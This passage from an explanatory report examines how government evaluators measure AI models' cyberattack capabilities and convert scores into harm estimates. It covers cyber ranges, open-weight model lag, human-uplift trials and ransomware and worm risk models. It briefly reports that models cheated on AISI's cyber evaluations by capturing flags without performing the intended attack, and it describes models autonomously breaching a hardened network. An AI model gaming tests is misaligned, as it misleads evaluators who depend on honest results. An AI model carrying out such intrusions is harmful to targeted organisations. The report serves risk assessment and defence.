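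These attacks cost far less to run than 20 hours of an expert's time. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, also made the least progress.

### A network without a planted route

The builders of a range like The Last Ones put a sequence of weaknesses into it, so a way through always exists. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately built route. AISI built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed its design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

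The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for corporate systems, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on its machines. The model has to gain administrator control of the research area. Of all the public tests, this is the closest to the scenario of espionage and intellectual property theft, although the model doesn't have to find or remove any secrets.

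Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had solved it.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
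| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten, and suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

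How the models succeeded may matter more than the count. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model can get a long way on a range with a planted route by recognising weaknesses it has read about, but in Zero Energy it had to work out an attack that the designers hadn't planned.

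AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model might improve them. But a wrongly configured router made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, though still without passwords. Nobody was defending the network, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. "Floor" is therefore a fair description of the models' skill on the network as it was set up, but it is doubtful whether they would do at least as well on the one AISI meant to build.

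Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, concluding that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two findings are compatible if the evaluators used different standards for "hardened", which has no agreed meaning.

AISI plans to fix the router problem by isolating the network better, and to test models starting both outside and inside the network. This would measure breaking into the network separately from spreading within it, which the current scores don't do. AISI also expects to test other companies' models. For now, public results don't show whether OpenAI's models are unusual.

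### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can monitor it. When a closed model reaches a new level of cyber skill, defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up.

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open one and comparing their release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

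The longer lag on the ranges has at least two possible explanations. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to follow a long plan. AISI can't tell which from the number of steps completed, and it gives the range results less weight because it has so few ranges. The difference matters for misuse because a person could supply a plan much more easily than make up for a model's missing skill.

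AISI tested Kimi K3, an open model, after making this estimate, and the results make a single figure for the lag harder to defend. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and completed no exploits on ExploitBench. An open model can therefore be three months behind in completing a task once and much further behind in completing it reliably.

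In December the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, put open models' lag at 4 to 6 months, citing AISI. He expects open models to reach skills comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so AISI's own range of 4 to 7 months would put an open equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This estimate assumes that open developers can repeat the recent jumps as quickly as they repeated earlier, smaller advances, but AISI warned in July that its results don't predict that.

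Open models can be useful to criminals even while they are less capable than closed ones, because they are cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A gang could make 40 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money, so it may prefer the weaker model where failed attempts have no consequences.

### Scenarios with and without a public test

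Nearly all these scores are for a model working alone. One exception is a method AISI published in early 2026 to measure how far text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Of the public government tests, it comes closest to the case of a criminal asking a model for advice. AISI didn't measure how much more a human attacker could do with the Astra models.

No public government test measures whether a model can write self-spreading malware. AISI tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and success rates on those tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But a worm spreads without a model, so a model's ability to copy itself is weak evidence that it can write one. Evaluators also have reason to be careful about testing for this, because a successful test would produce a worm.

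There is also no direct public test of deceiving staff to get into a network. AISI has published simulations of supply-chain attacks, but they test whether a model attacks a supplier without being told to.

Governments may well have private tests that cover some of these gaps. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

| Scenario | Public government test | What the test leaves out |
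|---|---|---|
| Mass cybercrime | Partly: AISI's fraud and cybercrime method; The Last Ones | Attacking many victims at once; negotiating and collecting ransoms |
| Intrusion into a company network | Yes: The Last Ones; Zero Energy | Getting in from outside; human defenders |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Partly: Cooling Tower | Hospitals, transport and other services; the effect on the public |
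| Espionage and theft of intellectual property | Partly: Zero Energy | Finding the secrets, copying them out and staying hidden for months |
| Self-spreading malware | None | The whole scenario |
| Zero-days in widely used software | Partly: ExploitBench; AISI's narrow tasks | Finding unknown flaws in products now in use |
| Deception of staff | None that tests it as a way into a network | Whether real employees believe the message |

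## How much does a test score say about an attack on a defended organisation?

A score records what a model did to one target under one set of conditions. To apply it to the pump manufacturer, an evaluator has to assume that the firm resembles the target and that the gang could use the model much as the evaluators did. AISI has been careful about the first assumption. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes only that the model, once someone has given it access, can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

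### Alarms that nobody answers

The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. Even a small chance of being stopped at each step adds up over the range's 32 steps. Suppose a model always finishes the undefended range. If each step had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that led someone to end the attack, the model would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. These chances are invented, and real alarms aren't independent of each other, but a firm that responds to its alarms could be much safer than the raw score implies.

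In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents built on language models succeeded 41–100% of the time on ranges without defenders, and 0–55% of the time after the researchers added defending agents, also built on language models. In a simulated military intelligence network of about 15 machines, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking over any of them. In a simulated company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%. A smaller defending model, which an organisation could run on its own computers, noticed the intruder in the company network in about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours.

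Two hours may be soon enough, because long attacks give defenders time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, and its fastest took over five. But the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were programs that watched the network continuously, while the pump manufacturer relies on an outside company that may not call back at night. The attacking agents were also older than the Astra models. The experiments are therefore good evidence that defenders lower a model's success rate, but weak evidence of how much they would lower it for this firm today.

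AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for malicious behaviour on each machine) and live incident response. Zero Energy had endpoint protection but nobody to respond to its alerts. According to Help Net Security, AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets, which intruders often use to move between machines. The systems also lacked updates issued since September 2026.

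Zero Energy differed from a real network in some ways that made the attack harder. The range was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines. It also lacked the cloud login services that most organisations now use, which could either block an intruder or provide another way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a warning from Peter Haigh of the NCSC that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. For a manufacturer with 400 employees and no security team, his second point is probably more important.

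### Where the attack starts

Scores on The Last Ones do not measure the ability to get into the network. This omission matters if the attacker is a novice with no money or contacts, but much less if the attacker is a gang that buys its access from a broker.

The starting point can also make a model look less capable than it is. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. It never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI learned nothing from the failure about the model's skill with such equipment. Evaluators could start some runs further along the attack chain to learn what the model could do for an attacker who already knew how to get past the office network.

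### Puzzles that always have a solution

Many capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that the tasks use smaller and simpler programs than real targets, and that they are designed to be solvable and entertaining. An attacker who examines the pump manufacturer's server doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw. The institute therefore thinks evaluators can't convert a score on these tasks directly into an estimate of skill at finding real vulnerabilities.

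It defends the puzzles as a way to show what a model can't do. If a model can't solve a puzzle that takes an expert an hour, it will probably fail at real work that takes an expert weeks. This argument was useful in 2024, when models failed at most puzzles. Leading models now solve nearly all of them, and an evaluator can learn little from a perfect score on short puzzles about whether a model can do weeks of real work.

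Testing models on real software avoids the problem, but people then have to check what the models find. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* relays an objection from the website Tom's Hardware that the company extrapolated this figure from fewer than 200 reports that people had reviewed. The sample size matters less than whether the reports were chosen at random and whether an attacker could use the flaws against a product with its normal defences on. If reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen reports and confirmed 90% of them, the true share of valid reports would probably be between 85% and 94%.

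### Remembered answers and shortcuts

A model's training data may have included the answers. The institute's list of sources includes public benchmarks, descriptions of known vulnerabilities and competitors' write-ups of old puzzles. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test.

GPT-6 Astra's score on one cyber benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's announcement. The model's memory of those vulnerabilities may not explain the whole drop, since the new tasks could also be harder.

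The more relevant score depends on the scenario. An attacker looking for zero-days needs a model that can handle flaws nobody has described, so the 39% score is the better guide. A gang that exploits announced flaws has access to the same write-ups as the model, and the model's ability to draw on them is part of the help it provides.

A model can raise its score by taking shortcuts. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the hidden string without carrying out the intended attack, the automatic scorer credits it with a skill it didn't use. Evaluators can catch some cheating by reading records of what the model did, but this takes far longer than reading a score.

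### Budgets, tools and time

A score can also underestimate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with more. Larger token budgets help recent models most, according to AISI. A fixed limit therefore underestimates the newest models most, and can make progress between generations look slower than it is.

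Evaluators whose budget matches the attacker's still have to decide how to use it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists longer reasoning, more tool use, and repeated attempts from which evaluators take the most common or the best answer. Taking the best answer is realistic only when the attacker can recognise it. An attacker can tell whether an exploit works, but a gang that gets ten different guesses about where a firm keeps its valuable files can't tell which is right without looking.

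Elicitation also affects scores. A model working as an agent needs a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work, and a poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak. The institute recommends trying prompts and scaffolds on a separate set of similar tasks, so that evaluators don't tailor them to the test. It also recommends checking the records for tools the model tried to use but didn't have.

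AISI uses a simple scaffold to measure time horizons, partly to keep results comparable over the years. It also didn't tune its tests for open-weight models, and thinks it may slightly underestimate them as a result, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If so, the true lag between open and closed models may be slightly shorter than the estimated 4 to 7 months.

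After a model is released, attackers and security researchers everywhere experiment with it and share better ways to use it. No evaluator can reproduce this, and the institute acknowledges that the field lacks good methods for estimating how much it adds to the model's capabilities. The institute suggests including an allowance for later gains, with a larger one for models with unusual designs. This is better than assuming no gain, but the size of the allowance is currently little more than a guess.

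Because AISI tests closed models with their safeguards off, its scores may overstate what a gang can do with those models now. The scores better indicate what the gang could do once an open model is equally capable.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Leaving out defenders makes the target too easy, while a small token budget or a poor scaffold makes the model perform below its ability. Giving a model ten times as many tokens wouldn't show how it copes with a security team.

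### People with and without a model

Scores from models working alone can't show how much a model would help a person carry out an attack. Few researchers have compared how well people do this with and without a model's help.

In an early comparison for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had novices and experts attempt one hacking challenge with only the open internet, then a different challenge with a language model. The model made no statistically significant difference to their progress (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, against a usual threshold of 0.05). Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, and no novice finished the fourth phase with or without it. But everyone used the model second, so practice, tiredness or a harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit or produced a false one. Meta acknowledged that it could not draw sound conclusions about the model's effect.

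AISI later commissioned a better study from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. They attempted three attack chains, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

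The researchers found little clear evidence that AI helped people finish a whole attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. None of these differences was statistically significant. The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage.

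An 18-point gain would be important if it were real, but the trial was too small to tell. If each group had 40 novices and 30% of those without AI finished, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 40 points. The trial would have needed roughly 110 novices in each group to detect an 18-point gain reliably. The harder chains couldn't have shown much uplift in any case, because almost nobody finished them with or without AI.

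Unlike AISI's own tests, the trial included the effect of safeguards. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. An ordinary criminal using a closed model would probably have similar trouble.

Newer models soon surpassed these results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people using 2025 chatbots had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when processes froze.

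Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. That seems likely, but they didn't test it, because they ran the agents themselves. They also changed the model and the software around it at the same time, so the results don't show how well the 2025 models would have done as agents. In one case, a model had an easier task because it built on what a different model had already done to the target. The researchers note that real intruders could benefit in the same way if a company cleans up badly after a break-in.

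The remaining evidence is weaker. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams benefited considerably and less skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial, where novices seemed to gain more. But teams chose whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others in many ways. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework. A study of one student can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how much beginners gain on average.

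Language models can help defenders too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network data got significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. A test of attack skills alone doesn't measure this, so even an accurate estimate of how much a model helps a gang wouldn't show how the balance between the gang and its victims changes.

For now, scenarios about novices depend mostly on inference. The only trial with random assignment used outdated models, and its main positive result could be due to chance. These weak results aren't very reassuring, because the strongest 2026 models can do far more by themselves than those chatbots could help people do. An agent makes much of the coaching in NIST's accessibility example unnecessary, but the novice still has to get past the model's safeguards, choose a victim, find a way in and collect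 the money. A useful new trial would give novices agents with safeguards switched on and ask them to attack a defended network from outside. It would need a few hundred participants.

### Capability as one part of risk

Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on measuring capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a benchmark covers only part of what a risk assessment needs. Evaluators must first identify a hazard, meaning a specific way to misuse a model, and then estimate how often attackers will misuse it that way and how much harm will follow.

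How often attackers use a model depends partly on its skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the networking company Cisco, add four other factors: whether the model cuts costs, lets attackers hit many victims at once, is easy for beginners to use, and helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

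Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models make convincing messages easy to write. Another count of phishing rose until March 2023, then dropped suddenly when Freenom stopped offering free web addresses. They infer that writing the messages was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's messages are would measure a quality those scammers don't want.

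The example is less decisive than it looks. If criminals used models to write better messages to the same number of people, more attacks would succeed even though the number of attacks stayed the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also concede that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

The researchers tested their approach on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 realistic requests and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests but gave correct answers to only 33–55%. On an existing benchmark of openly malicious requests, the same models complied only 8–34% of the time, so evaluators who test safeguards with such requests may greatly overestimate how strong the safeguards are.

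Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, even though the compliance rate alone might have seemed alarming. They reasoned that the chatbots sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. But their judgement applies only to a narrow kind of assistance, because none of their 100 requests dealt with getting into a network or moving through it. The gang attacking the pump manufacturer probably needs most help with those steps.

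They recommend that evaluators:

- assess likely adoption and harm before building a test;
- work with companies' security teams, who see real attacks;
- compare models with the tools attackers already have, and include costs;
- track how easily people without expertise can use a capability;
- state clearly when a result measures capability and nothing else.

They also consider the objection that evaluators should test widely to get early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They reply that resources are limited, so researchers have to set priorities. Evaluators could reasonably do both by running cheap tests across many skills and saving expensive ones, such as defended ranges and human trials, for the scenarios that look most serious.

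### The critique after 2026

Applied to the models of 2026, the same factors lead to a different judgement.

| Factor | Judgement on chatbots in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and scale | No large savings or growth in the number of attacks | Sperisen and colleagues had agents solve all their challenges for under $20, with little supervision |
| Ease of use | Quicker learning, but novices still couldn't carry out whole attacks | Simple prompts were enough on the same challenges |
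| Evading defences | No change expected | GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion in tests by Irregular; its effect on human defenders is unknown |
| New kinds of attack | Existing techniques, carried out faster | The Astra models devised techniques of their own on Zero Energy, but in pursuit of a familiar goal |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated part of this. They wrote that the risk would rise considerably if tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack became openly available, and they expected more attackers to adopt agents once building them no longer required custom software and great skill. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has since finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and Claude Code comes ready to use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method still seems sound, but the "moderate" rating no longer fits the most capable tools.

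Sceptics also have some evidence from 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This fits the claim that skill does not turn directly into harm. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, criminals need time to change how they work, and a spy's best operations may stay hidden for years. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about mass cybercrime, where the damage would build up through many ordinary attacks on firms like the pump manufacturer.

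## How is a test result converted into an estimate of harm, and where is the line drawn?

A simple way to turn a capability into an estimate of harm is to work out how many more attacks it would allow. The cyber appendix to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines gives the example of a model that fully automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If each attack does as much harm on average as before, total harm rises to 25% above the baseline.

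If models automate a share *s* of the attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 1/(1 − *s*) times as many attacks. Automating half the work doubles the number of attacks, automating 80% multiplies it by five, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Automating one more small task can therefore matter a great deal once models do most of the work.

The baseline is the harm that a category of attack causes now, including direct losses, lost revenue and the cost of defences. If gangs cost manufacturers $400 million a year (an invented figure), the model in the example adds $100 million. If the true baseline is $800 million, it adds $200 million, so an error in the baseline changes the estimate in proportion. For harms with no obvious price, such as the theft of military secrets, the institute suggests using what governments and companies pay to prevent them, or a measure other than money.

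The true effect could be smaller than 25%. A gang that already attacks the easiest firms has to spend its extra time on harder ones. If the additional attempts succeed half as often as the old ones, the model increases harm by only 12.5%. But the effect could be larger, because attacks that take less work may attract more attackers. If each gang does 25% more harm and the number of gangs rises by 10%, total harm is 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375 times the baseline. The institute wants evaluators to work out whether such effects make the estimate too high or too low and correct for them, and it acknowledges that there is no agreed best method.

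### Rare disasters need a different sum

Scaling up a baseline works for ransomware because there are many attacks every year, but it works badly for a disaster that may not happen for a decade. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Spread over the ten years from 2016 to 2025, that is $1.1 billion a year. An evaluator who started counting in 2018 would leave out both worms and get a far lower baseline.

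For such events the institute recommends multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood:

*added risk = impact × (yearly chance with the model − yearly chance without it)*

If a worm would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly chance from 2% to 6%, the expected loss rises by $400 million a year. But most years would bring no loss and an occasional year would bring a loss of $10 billion, which a government might find much harder to cope with than a steady cost with the same average.

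The two likelihoods have to come from experts or past cases, since no test produces them. A test on a cyber range can show that a model can take over a network, but not how many people would use it to do so.

### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published the most detailed public attempt to connect test scores with harm. Their nine scenarios are:

- an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments by email;
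- data theft and extortion using purchased passwords;
- a broker who steals passwords to sell to other criminals;
- denial of service against banks and other companies;
- ransomware on a small or medium-sized firm;
- ransomware on a large firm;
- sabotage of a regional electricity company;
- sabotage of a multi-state electricity company;
- espionage by a leading state against a defence contractor.

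The researchers chose nine attacks that were common and realistic, and left out those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Because this selection favours attacks that AI probably makes worse, the nine can't show that AI makes cyberattacks worse in general.

Each scenario multiplies four factors:

*expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

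The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage, since the attacker has to complete every necessary one. The researchers first estimate all the factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. Then they ask how each would change if attackers had a model with a given score.

The scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and measure a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve. They rank Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank its tasks in several ways and an expert check part of the ranking.

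An expert then estimates, for example, how many gangs would attack small firms, and how often they would get in, if a model could solve a given task and all the easier ones. For each estimate, the expert gives a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The ransomware scenario for small firms has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their estimates with each other and made them again.

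The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only that one scenario because the work took so long. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one real expert looked for implausible answers.

A computer then draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts' ranges. The result is a spread of possible losses.

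### One scenario in numbers

The scenario for small firms resembles the attack on the pump manufacturer, but its targets are slightly smaller, with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million. Gangs of about ten people rent ransomware, get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, then steal the firm's data and encrypt its computers.

To estimate how many such gangs exist without help from AI, the researchers narrow down a larger group:

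| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Affiliates of ransomware suppliers | 700 |
| Those that are gangs of about ten people | 200 |
| Those that attack firms of this size (40%) | 80 |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data (40%) | 32 |
| Those that get in by exploiting a flaw (29%) | about 10 |

To estimate the number of attempts, the researchers assume that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 days. With six members working on attacks, the gang could start about six a week, but the researchers halve this because people have to wait for one another. That gives about 150 attempts a year. Two other calculations give 350 and 400, and they settle on 200.

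The researchers put the chance of success at about 10%. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed 200 times in total. If 30% of those victims pay an average of $100,000, as the researchers assume elsewhere, the gangs collect $6 million a year. Victims also face recovery costs and lost business. If each successful attack cost a firm $500,000 in all (an invented figure), the yearly loss would be $100 million.

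Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model lets each gang make 250 attempts and raises the success rate to 15%. The gangs would then succeed 375 times, and losses would rise to $187.5 million. The model would have increased the risk by a factor of 1.875.

Murray and colleagues also work out how much each factor contributes to an increase. They compare the logarithms of the gains because the factors multiply. In this example, the number of attempts rose by a factor of 1.25 (logarithm 0.22) and the success rate by a factor of 1.5 (logarithm 0.41), so about 35% of the increase comes from more attempts and 65% from the higher success rate.

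The baseline is uncertain. The researchers estimate that there are 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, which gives a total of 75 to 20,000 attacks a year. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but if their errors are independent, the highest plausible total is still about sixty times the lowest.

One calculation also depends on whether an attacker is one person or a gang. The ransomware supplier LockBit had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate each year. The researchers treat such figures as successes per person and multiply them by ten for a gang of ten. If some affiliates were already whole gangs, their figures should not be multiplied, and the baseline could be several times too high.

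An error in the baseline matters less for a ratio than for a dollar amount. If the model multiplies risk by 1.875, that factor is the same whether the baseline is $10 million or $100 million. But a government needs an accurate baseline to tell whether the added loss exceeds a dollar threshold.

### What the nine models found

Seven of the nine scenarios showed more risk than the baseline with the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The amateur email fraud scenario had the largest relative increase. The estimates rose significantly again when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task.

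Murray and colleagues found that AI did not systematically help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. An increase in attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario, which is surprising given how much attention automation gets. The explanations the language model generated for this included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for extra attacks.

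The researchers also compared small and large targets to see whether AI would encourage attackers to pursue larger ones. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity companies, more attackers targeted the large ones as AI capability rose, although successful attacks increased more against the small ones.

Two scenarios, espionage and ransomware on large firms, had lower estimated risk with AI than without it. The language model's rationale was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop probably comes from the method. Suppose a baseline estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40. The researchers' formula for averages, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, gives 13.5. If the language model's estimates are then 5, 10 and 15, the average is 10. The estimated risk falls by about a quarter although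 the most likely value hasn't changed. The researchers noticed that the language model often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the espionage result is poor evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

Comparing the language model's estimates with the experts' is the most important check on the other results. The two were close on probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% below the experts', its total would be 97% lower. For the ransomware scenario, the experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

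It is hard to say which is right. The experts also disagreed with one another, and those whose answers were far from the group's average didn't reliably give wider ranges. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Since eight scenarios rely on the language model alone, their totals may well be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers to make decisions.

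The models also leave out things that would lower the risk. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Evaluators could partly correct for safeguards by multiplying the added risk by the chance that an attacker gets past them. If half of attackers got past them, the added risk would be about half as large.

Harm from entirely new attacks is harder to estimate. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so evaluators have to guess the number of attacks directly. Another problem is that any two models that solve every task in a benchmark get the same estimate of harm, even if one is more capable.

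Still, explicit numbers are easier to check and correct than a warning that risk will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses barely change, something in the model was wrong, and researchers can check each factor to find the mistake.

### A model of AI-assisted worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examine one kind of rare disaster in much more depth, a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

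They argue that the inability to develop an "elite exploit" is what holds most attackers back. Such an exploit works without the victim clicking on anything, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million systems. The leak of the NSA's exploits in April 2017 is unusually good evidence for this. Within two months attackers had used the leaked code in both worms, which suggests that the rest of the work was comparatively easy.

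Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiply two probabilities:

- capability, the chance that attackers in the class could launch such a worm within a year if they wanted to;
- willingness, the chance that at least one of them would want to if able.

The product, *p*, is the chance of an attack from that class. Adding the five chances would double-count years in which more than one class attacks, so the model calculates the chance that at least one does:

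*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

It then multiplies *P* by the damage. The attacker numbers in this table are GovAI's rough estimates, but the probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Class | Number of attackers | Yearly chance without the model | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 0% | 15% |
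| Well-known criminal groups and similar organisations | 100–1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 6% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 5% | 5% |
| At least one attack | | 10% | 32% |

If the worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the model raises the expected loss from about $1.0 billion to $3.2 billion a year. Nearly all of this $2.2 billion increase comes from professional hackers and criminals, because the leading states could already carry out such an attack.

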